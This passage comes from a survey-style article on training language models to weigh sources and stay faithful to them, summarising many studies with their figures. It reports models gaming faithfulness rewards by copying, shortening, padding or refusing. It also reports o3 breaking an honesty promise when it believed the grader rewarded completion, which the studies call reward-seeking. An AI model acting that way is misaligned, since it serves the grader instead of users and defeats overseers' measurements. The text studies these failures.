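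The stated prior is also a single number for all sources, so it cannot distinguish an encyclopaedia from a satirical website. The database facts in the main experiments have no author or publisher, the clues a person would probably have used to dismiss the advice about glue.

### What this leaves for training to do

Pham Van and Tran fitted the two small components to labelled examples and left the language model unchanged. *When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the language model untrained. One copy of the model defends the passage, another argues against it without seeing it, and a third judges the debate. If the judge rejects the passage, the system answers from memory when the model is confident and declines to answer otherwise. With GPT-4o, the method raised accuracy on altered passages from 42.3% to 54.5% but lowered accuracy on correct ones from 99.3% to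 94.7%. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, it lowered overall accuracy by about a point.

These results show that much of the knowledge needed to judge sources is already in the model, but they don't rule out training it to make that judgement. A reward for correct answers would favour believing good sources and rejecting bad ones, but the policy would learn a balance suited to its training data. If half the training pages were false, it would apply a rule suited to that share wherever people used the model. A developer could state the share in the prompt and vary it during training. Wu and colleagues tried something similar with confidence thresholds, but the stated number had little effect on their model's behaviour.

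### Learning when to abandon a familiar rule

With ordinary language models, nobody knows exactly how strong the prior is or how far the evidence should shift it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, at the University of Deusto, built a game in which both are known. A player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. After $k$ failures with the key, the player should believe that the lock has changed with probability

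$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^{k}}$$

The belief starts at 5% and rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one attempt remains, the hammer is the better choice once the belief passes 44%. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice before switching.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched with a probability equal to its belief. The models copied this closely, assigning the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for getting out of the room in time, which changed these probabilities to 10% and 77%. This training made the models switch more often when switching raised the expected reward and less often when it didn't.

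This follows from the reward. If the hammer has a 57% chance of being right, a player who picks it 57% of the time wins 47% of last attempts, while one who always picks it wins 57%. Hedging lowers the reward, so training pushes the model towards always picking the most likely option. Its choices improve, but its probabilities no longer show how uncertain the situation is. A proper scoring rule would also reward the model for stating that uncertainty.

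GRPO could also fail to teach the switch at all if it was too rare in the games the models first learned from. When the player in those games had switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the player had switched in 1 in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned to, and training cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. The key still won most games, so GRPO kept reinforcing it. Runs also tended to learn the switch for all nine of the rules tested, each with its own obstacle and tools, or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none and 53 for all nine.

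The number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run would learn to switch, and the researchers could estimate this number before training. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. With four to eight times more training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly the result predicted from the number of groups.

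Large groups did worse with the same number of attempts because fewer of them had a changed lock. Dividing 102,400 attempts into groups of 256 gives 400 groups, and the lock has changed in only about 20 of them, so at most that many can contain a winning switch. Only 1 of 10 runs learned. Groups of 4 give about 1,280 groups with a changed lock, and 9 of 10 runs learned.

A search assistant should reject false pages, but successful rejections are rare in training. Suppose 5% of the training pages are false, and the model knows the truth in half of those cases. When it knows the truth, it states it only 8% of the time, about as often as Qwen did when Pham Van and Tran gave it wrong evidence. With groups of eight answers per question, 1,000 questions would yield about 12 groups in which at least one answer correctly rejected a false page. Adding false pages would produce more of these groups,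 but would also teach the model that sources are less reliable than they are.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and this training method. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and changes such as a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of groups needed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran a preliminary test of OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained model, but it could not play whole games reliably enough to be trained.

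### Pairs that include good and bad sources

Training on preference pairs avoids having to wait for a model to produce rare successes. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) built pairs from questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but got wrong after a misleading one. The preferred response is correct, and the rejected one follows the misleading hint. Their method, SCOPE, uses the same pair of responses with four versions of the prompt, which contain no hint, a misleading hint, a correct hint or an irrelevant hint. It then runs ordinary DPO, weighting the four versions equally.

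Their test has 1,000 questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning, each in the same four versions. The last column shows the share of answers that were right without a hint but wrong with a misleading one.

| Model | Method | No hint | Misleading | Correct hint | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| | Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
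| | DPO, misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| | SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| | Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| | DPO, misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| | SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

Training Llama only on misleading hints reduced its accuracy with correct hints from 78.5% to 56.4%. That model would still have looked successful on a test with only misleading hints. SCOPE avoided this loss, but a warning in the prompt achieved most of the same resistance to misleading hints without training. Sun and colleagues say that SCOPE roughly halves the last column on both models, though on Llama it falls by only about a third.

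Because SCOPE selects questions that the model could already answer, its pairs give the model little practice in accepting corrections. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models for situated faithfulness, which means giving the right answer whether the supplied text is right or wrong. Their score averages accuracy on right and wrong texts. A wrong text can't help with a question that the model couldn't answer anyway, which limits the score. Llama-3-8B answered 47.4% of the questions from memory, so its maximum score was (100 + 47.4)/2, or 73.7%.

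Huang and colleagues had the model write its own training pairs. When its remembered answer was wrong, they gave it a correct text. To get the preferred response, they asked the model to explain why the text was right. To get the rejected response, they falsely told the model that its own answer was right and asked it to defend that answer. When the remembered answer was right, the model defended it against a wrong text in the preferred response.

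Before training, the model could recall the relevant facts and still ignore them. In one case, it listed the years in which Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago, then accepted a passage that said he was mayor of Philadelphia. Training raised the average score from 53.5% to 62.4%. On incorrect texts taken from real mistakes in Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 71.6%.

With a plain instruction to use the text, the untrained model averaged only 51.0% accuracy, scoring 91.8% when the text was right and 10.2% when it was wrong. The trained model was less accurate on right texts, at 82.5%, but more accurate on wrong ones, at 42.3%. The untrained model with the plain instruction therefore gives more correct answers when more than about 77% of texts are right.

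Larger models needed less help. Simply telling GPT-4o that the text might be wrong and letting it weigh the two sources raised its score by up to 24.2 points over the plain instruction.

### Accepting a correction and resisting pressure

The source can also be another speaker in a conversation. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions, with instructions to be persuasive, stubborn or agreeable. At each turn the models wrote several alternative replies, and the discussion branched from each one. A reply earned a point for a correct answer, plus a point for every correct answer further along its branches, so even a bare "I disagree" could outscore other replies if it led to the right answer later. Comparing replies to the same remark produced preference pairs for DPO.

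They tested Llama-3.1-70B on conversations in which the other speaker was wrong in half the cases and right in the rest.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Models trained only to resist lost the ability to accept corrections, and some learned to refuse to answer at all. Training on both resisting and accepting corrections also stopped the model from backing down when the user merely expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure. In that test, the original model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the trained model's stayed at about 73%.

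Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what determined whether a trained 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted the outcome in 96% of cases. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose the answer it rated more plausible. This strategy works well for trivia the model can partly recall but poorly for news or other surprising truths, and it does not depend on who is speaking.

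### How easily current systems are misled

A language model can also rely on a source when the task forbids it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, showed models a passage but told them to answer only from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Under the opposite instruction, to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when it agreed with the model's memory.

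In October 2026, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often fifteen systems gave up a correct answer for a planted wrong one. They first asked each question without documents. They then edited one statement in a supporting document so that it gave a particular wrong answer, and counted how often a system that had been right adopted it. A strict instruction made the documents the main authority even if they seemed mistaken, while a permissive one let the system overrule them. These are the averages on TriviaQA:

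| Systems | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7–9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained with reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer about 20% of the time under the strict instruction and 8% under the permissive one. On US medical licensing questions, its rates were 21% and 10%. A system that follows a false document under the strict instruction is doing what it was told, so the permissive results are a fairer measure of judgement. The strict instruction had no clear benefit, since average accuracy on unedited documents was almost the same under both instructions.

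Under the strict instruction, systems also adopted the planted answer more often when it came near the end of the text (37.0% of the time) than in the middle (30.3%), though an answer's position has nothing to do with whether it is true.

The search agents were the most easily misled, but Zhou and colleagues don't attribute this to reinforcement learning, because the agents differ from the other systems in too many ways. The Deusto experiment suggests one possible cause. If an agent's training documents were mostly reliable, it would seldom have been rewarded for rejecting one. Testing this would require measuring the same agents before and after training, with a known share of false documents.

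## How do models raise a faithfulness reward without becoming more faithful?

A reward for following sources can fail even when every source is true. The usual reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker marks as supported by the source, and the surest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on this reward learn to copy. Wu and colleagues saw an early hint of this in 2023, when their model copied large parts of the passages after they stopped rewarding relevance.

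### Why the reward favours copying

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. If copied words make up at least half of a sentence, they call the sentence copied. Otherwise they treat it as the model's own writing. Suppose the checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_w$ of the written ones, and that a share $c$ of all sentences is copied. The reward is then

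$$R=(1-c)\,s_w+c\,s_c=s_w+c\,(s_c-s_w)$$

If the checker accepts 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 95% of those it copies, a model that copies 30% of its sentences gets an average reward of 0.845. Copying 70% raises the reward to 0.905, although the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable than before.

Both the checker and human annotators found errors more often in sentences that models wrote themselves than in sentences they copied. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers, people marked errors in 12.2% of written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. The bias toward copying also appears without any training. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of eight raised the share of copied words for every model and dataset tested.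 Picking the best of many samples, as WebGPT and GopherCite did, therefore does not avoid the bias.

Copying does make an answer more faithful in one sense, because the passages support a copied sentence, and GopherCite quoted its sources on purpose. But the prompt in these experiments asked for a complete answer in the model's own words. Readers often need one, because the information may be spread over several pages or buried in other material. A higher reward earned by copying doesn't measure how reliably a model writes such answers.

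### What training did

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA after different kinds of training. "Empty" is the share of its supported written sentences that the checker would accept given the question alone. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. "Exact match" is the share of known short answers that appear in the reply.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty | Refusals | Exact match |
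|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO raised the reward to 98.9, close to its maximum, while the answers got much worse. By the end, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying explains only part of the rise, because at the checker's rates from before training, an entirely copied answer would earn about 95.8 on average. The rest probably came from brevity. If one sentence in three is unsupported, deleting it raises the reward from 67 to 100, and a 14-word answer has room for little more than one sentence.

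Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B copied only 4.6% of its words and settled on simple stock sentences, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned a reward of 99.8, but exact match was only 0.5%.

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the Qwen model's answers became shorter and less informative, and it refused more than twice as often. The formula for the best policy shows why the penalty can't solve the problem. With the weight used here, $b=0.04$, the best policy favors a fully supported answer over an answer with one unsupported sentence in five by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.04}$, or about 148, more than the original model does. The factor is the same whether the model achieves full support by writing better, copying or leaving things out. A heavier penalty would therefore shrink real gains in faithfulness along with gains from copying or omission.

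The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiple to the measured gap between $s_c$ and $s_w$, so that on average a copied sentence would receive no more reward than a written one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. Its reward still averaged 92.0, so the checker must have scored most of those refusals as supported. Across all the models and datasets, 47% of the refusals under this penalty were responses to questions that the passages at least partly answered.

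DPO also increased copying, because its preferred answers were the better supported ones, which tended to contain more copying. Copying still rose, to 44.9%, when the researchers used only pairs in which both answers contained about the same amount of copying.

### Giving credit only for written sentences

Another weakness of GRPO is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A copied sentence therefore becomes more likely if the answer scores well, and a well-supported sentence becomes less likely if the answer scores badly. In samples from the untrained models, among the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have made 72.0% of the copied sentences more likely, along with 75.5% of the informative, supported sentences the models wrote themselves and 58.8% of the empty sentences.

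The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences instead of answers. Each sentence has to pass three tests:

- It must not be copied, by the rule above.
- The checker must not accept it when it sees the question in place of the passages, which rules out empty sentences.
- The checker must accept it when it sees the passages.

A sentence that fails any test earns zero. One that passes all three earns a credit that depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

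$$1+\log_2 p \qquad (p>0.5)$$

The reward is 0 when the checker's confidence is at the 50% threshold, 0.58 at 75%, 0.85 at 90% and 1 at 100%, so a sentence that barely passes the threshold receives little reward.

Suppose the page for the Eiffel Tower question reads "The tower opened to the public in May 1889". Repeating that sentence earns nothing because it is copied. "The Eiffel Tower opened in a certain year" should also earn nothing, because the question already implies it. "Victor Hugo designed it" fails the support test. "Visitors could first go up in 1889" should earn credit.

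The next step compares each sentence's credit with the mean and standard deviation over all the sentences in the group of sampled answers. Suppose a group has just two answers, each with three sentences. Both contain two written sentences that earn full credit. The third sentence is copied in one answer and unsupported in the other. The ordinary reward is 1 for the first answer and 0.67 for the second, and the advantages are:

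| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, written and supported | +1 | +0.71 |
| First answer, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| Second answer, written and supported | −1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

Deleting the bad sentence no longer raises the reward for the rest of the answer either, because each sentence is rewarded separately. The method needs one extra call to the checker per sentence but no new model.

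### How well it worked

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two datasets and on three others not used in training, for 20 combinations in total. At the median, ASC cut the share of written sentences that were unsupported by 38%, and answers contained 46% more supported written sentences. Models other than the training checker made both measurements. In all 20 combinations, the trained model also copied less, wrote fewer empty sentences and refused less often than before training.

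The rival methods also cut the error rate, by 31–36% at the median, and ASC did not have the lowest average on any of the four models. With the copy penalty, Qwen3.5-9B reached an error rate of 0.9%, compared with 2.9% for ASC, but it did so by declining 80% of the questions. A stronger rival method keeps the comparison between sentences but drops the copy and emptiness tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average error rate was 10.7%, against 10.9% for ASC. However, the resulting model copied more than the untrained model and wrote only 1.04 supported sentences of its own per answer, against 1.57.

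Whether ASC is the best method thus depends on how much extra copying one tolerates. Pham and colleagues disqualify a result if copying, empty answers or refusals rise by more than 3 points, or if answers become more than 15% shorter. Under that rule, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. Raising the 3-point limit to 10 reduces that to 8. The gain in supported written sentences is more reliable, because a model can't achieve it by copying or by not answering.

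Human annotators found a smaller improvement than the automatic judge did. On ELI5, a set of questions that need explanations, two annotators judged 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of about a quarter. The automatic judge's labels gave a reduction of 38% for the same model and dataset. When the annotators compared 75 pairs of whole answers, they preferred ASC's answer in 22 pairs and the original model's in 12, and rated the other 41 as ties. Evaluations by two language models showed no difference in overall quality.

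Removing parts of the Qwen3.5-9B run one at a time showed their separate effects. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose from 22% to 33%, above the untrained model's 28%. Without the emptiness test, the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. With a single advantage for the whole answer, the model wrote slightly more, and the error rate rose on four of the five datasets.

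ASC's clearest drawback is its effect on refusals. It gives credit only for informative sentences, so it teaches a model to answer even when the passages don't contain the answer. Before training, 85% of the models' refusals were on such questions. The trained models answered most of these questions, and the judge usually preferred the refusal to the new answer. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for grounded refusals like the one in Trust-Align, but haven't tried it.

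The copy test also compares only wording, so a close paraphrase passes. The models showed little sign of exploiting this. After training, 9.2% of their written sentences fell just below the threshold for copying, compared with 11.3% before, and near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn to exploit it. The method also treats a quotation like a fabrication, so it is unsuitable where exact wording matters, as in a contract.

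### When the reward counts true claims

A factuality reward measures whether claims are true, usually by checking them through web search. The prompt contains no passages for the model to copy, but the model can still raise its reward by writing shorter or less informative answers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe both problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Like Luo and colleagues, they used VeriScore's method of checking claims against search results. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, one safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones and is far easier to produce. Adding a bonus for the number of supported claims can encourage a model to pad its answer with correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were hard to find, and then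 listed many correct facts about immigration law. At the extreme, a model could score very well by reciting the same accurate encyclopaedia article in reply to every question.

Their reward has three parts. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer and supports $F$ of them, the answer earns

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf 1[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

and an answer in the wrong format earns −1. The 1 in the first denominator is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also takes away some of the advantage of very short answers. A single correct claim earns 0.5, while 18 correct claims out of 20 earn 0.86. For the last term, a language model compares the answer with one from the model before training.

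The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of careful reasoning, then ran GRPO with different weights. The figures are averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o made the comparisons in the last column, where 50% means no preference.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
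| Share supported only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Plus detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Plus relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Among the rewards that led to a high share of supported claims, the second scored best on the two factuality measures. But its answers did worst when GPT-4o compared them with the original model's, because the model had padded them with true but general statements. Only this comparison revealed the padding. In the last row, detail carries more weight and the padding returns. At $\lambda=0.1$, going from 20 supported claims to 56 adds as much reward as beating the original answer.

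The paper presents a three-part reward, but its main model uses $\lambda=0$, so the detail bonus did not affect the headline results. No humans checked those results, and VeriScore provided both the reward and the evaluation, though it used different models for each. The relevance term also depends on the quality of its judge. A judge that gives higher scores to confident or lengthy answers, as human judges and reward models often do, would bring those biases back into the reward.

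### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, attribute part of this problem to partial credit. When a score can rise in small steps, the policy can gain reward from small changes of style, which may affect the checker's verdict without making the answer truer. Their reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise.

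"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. A model that always declined would therefore get the maximum reward, but the KL penalty prevents this. If the penalty is light, the best policy almost never gives an answer with a reward of 0, and it keeps the other answers in their original proportions. Suppose a model starts out answering a question correctly 30% of the time, answering wrongly 60% of the time and saying "I don't know" 10% of the time. Without the wrong answers, it is right 75% of the time and declines 25% of the time. If it had started out right only 2% of the time and wrong 88% of the time, it would end up declining 83% of the time. The model therefore declines most often on the questions it was least likely to answer correctly, even though the reward doesn't measure confidence.

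The results for Qwen3-8B are consistent with this. After training, the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, which are mostly about obscure subjects. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told not to decline, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

In long answers, the model mostly dropped what it had got wrong. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, and the number of correct claims hardly moved, from 8.8 to 8.6. The comparison with a VeriScore reward looks like this:

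| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model judges how good the answers are. Binary RAR and VeriScore give similar results on long answers, and the main difference is that the VeriScore model's gains came with vaguer text. But the paper describes that reward as VeriScore alone, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent such vagueness, so the table doesn't show that Binary RAR beats their full reward.

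A model can also raise its binary RAR reward by writing very little. In one experiment with a KL weight of 0.001, the model produced short, uninformative answers that rarely contradicted anything, and its AlpacaEval score fell. A weight of 0.003 prevented this, but the main Qwen3-8B model still used 0.001. The researchers planned to stop training once any general benchmark had dropped by more than 10%, so the stopping rule is part of the reason the model kept the skills it did. The KL penalty helps more here than it did for Pham and colleagues, perhaps because a model that stays near its starting point already writes reasonably full answers, and the reward depends only on avoiding contradictions.

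A reward that checks only for contradictions also lets an invented name pass if the retrieved pages don't mention who designed the Eiffel Tower's lifts. This makes the reward less likely to penalize true claims when a search fails, but it is too lax for a search assistant that is supposed to keep to its sources. Giving partial credit for the share of uncontradicted claims didn't work either, because the model then wrote true statements that were less relevant to the question.

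### Do models learn to please the grader?

None of these failures requires a model to know that a checker exists. If copied sentences earn more reward, training makes copying more common. A model might also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model can do either without the other. For instance, a reward-seeking model might refrain from cheating on a test only because it expects the grader to notice.

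Behaviour alone usually can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do the task act alike whenever the grader rewards the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes. Two copies of a model are fine-tuned on different sets of invented documents. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The second copy's documents describe a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who value finishing the task at all costs. If the second copy then behaves more honestly than the first, the model is following the grader's supposed preferences over the leaders', so it is seeking reward. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but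 models sometimes recognised such a statement as a test.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
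|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. On 14 coding tasks, the model also became more likely to use whatever coding style it believed the grader liked, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86. This last result is the most relevant to faithfulness rewards because it suggests that learning one kind of reward hacking can make a model more attentive to graders in general.

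But this is only a suggestion, because the experiments concerned promises and code, and none of the graders checked whether a source supported the model's claims. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a small project for a training course, and its result shows at most that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't always have this effect.

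Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The variety of the training tasks may be one such pressure. In the simple mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if the model rarely reasons about rewards at the start. If that holds for real models, reward-seeking is unlikely to develop in the narrow training runs in this section, which use one reward and one type of question. It would be more likely to develop if a company mixed a faithfulness reward into a large and varied training run.

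Højmark and colleagues' method could settle whether a model like Pham and colleagues' copies from habit or because of what it has learned about its checker. A researcher would teach one version of the model that the checker accepts copied sentences and another that it rejects them. If both versions kept copying, the cause would be habit, which a better reward such as ASC should be able to replace. If only the first did, the copying would depend on what the model had learned about the checker. A better reward might then change the model's behaviour only where it predicted a check, and a good score on a faithfulness benchmark would be weak evidence of how it writes elsewhere.

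## Does a supported answer show that the model used the source?

A model must at least have read a page to copy a sentence from it, but if it writes "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" in its own words, it may have recalled the date and then found a page to cite. A support checker can't determine whether an answer came from the page or from memory, and neither could the judges who rated GopherCite's quotations.

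Whether a model relies on the page or on its memory matters when the page changes. If a hospital revises a dosage guideline, a model that relies on memory will give the old dose instead of the one on the page. A high support score is a poor predictor of this error if the test pages agreed with the model's memory.

### Citations added after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. The third condition goes beyond the usual meaning of faithfulness, which requires only support. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

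Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for supporting pages afterwards. Others write the citations together with the answer, so the citations could reflect the sources the model actually used. Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the second kind, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents.

For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A phrase with no context is not evidence, so the model should not cite the document for it. The model repeated the phrase in 63–70% of the new answers. When it did, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but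 previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it before for something else.

The paper's summary is that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, which is more than the test can show. The model seems to attach citations partly by matching words, at least among documents on the right subject. But the answer may still have come from one of the original passages, and the model may have cited the wrong document. The test also assumes that the added phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they haven't checked. They tested only one model.

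### Rewarding the links in a search

Search agents leave a longer record than a citation. They write some reasoning, send a query, read the results, reason again and finally answer. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measure three links in this record:

- Think–Search: does the query follow from a need that the reasoning has just identified?
- Information–Think: does the reasoning after a search draw properly on the results?
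- Think–Answer: does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer?

Suppose an agent writes that it needs the tower's opening date, searches for it, and finds a page that gives 1889. If it then writes "The page gives 1889" and answers "1889", all three links hold. If it ignores the page and writes "Next I need the architect's name", the second link is broken.

Search-R1, an agent rewarded in training only for correct answers, was strong on the first link and weaker on the second. On HotpotQA's two-paragraph questions, a Claude model judged that only 56% of Search-R1's reasoning after a search made proper use of the results. An agent's accuracy was not a reliable sign of how well it used what it found. Another agent, DeSA-7B, answered nearly as many of these questions correctly, but only 16% of its reasoning after a search made proper use of the results.

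VERITAS, the training method that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds two of the links to the reward:

$$R=r_{\text{answer}}+0.05\,r_{\text{info-think}}+0.02\,r_{\text{think-answer}}$$

They left out Think–Search because the agents already did well on it. With these weights, a wrong answer with perfect links earns 0.07, while a right answer with broken links earns 1. The extra terms therefore mostly affect the choice between routes to equally good answers.

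A 14-billion-parameter model scores Information–Think during training. It was trained on about 24,000 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its scores agreed with those of one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. Think–Answer uses a string match, which checks only whether the answer appears in the last piece of reasoning. During the first pass through the data, the policy is rewarded only for correct answers, and the other two terms are then phased in gradually.

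These are averages over seven sets of questions, all for versions of the same 7-billion-parameter agent:

| Reward | Right answers | Information–Think | Think–Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| The same, plus correct format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Right answers and Information–Think | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Right answers and both links | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

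The second row shows that a reward that looks harmless can have unwanted effects. A bonus for correct formatting slightly raised accuracy, but the agent often issued one query after another without discussing what it had found. It kept searching until it reached the limit and then had to answer, so the answer rarely appeared in its reasoning.

VERITAS improved both links without lowering accuracy. However, the model that scored Information–Think in this table also supplied the reward. Zhou and colleagues say they avoided this circularity by using a newer Claude model as the judge, but that applies to their survey of existing agents, not to the agents they trained. The gain was also uneven, at 17 points on Natural Questions, which was part of the training data, and half a point on 2Wiki, which was not.

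When they used the Information–Think reward from the start, that score rose further, to 76.6%, and accuracy was 43.3%. They interpret the rise as reward hacking, but it could equally be a real improvement in the use of evidence, because accuracy was no lower than Search-R1's. Only a judge not used in training could settle which it was.

### Scoring each step against the source

A similar approach checks every step of the reasoning against the supplied text. *GRACE: Step-Level Benchmark for Faithful Reasoning over Context* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) introduces a test for such checks. A step passes if the text supports every claim in it or if the claims follow logically from the text. This GRACE is unrelated to the abstention method and the Wikidata benchmark of the same name.

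People labelled 2,044 steps from 437 pieces of reasoning, chosen because automatic judges had disagreed about them. Of the pieces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Rewarding only the answer would therefore have reinforced many of the unsupported steps.

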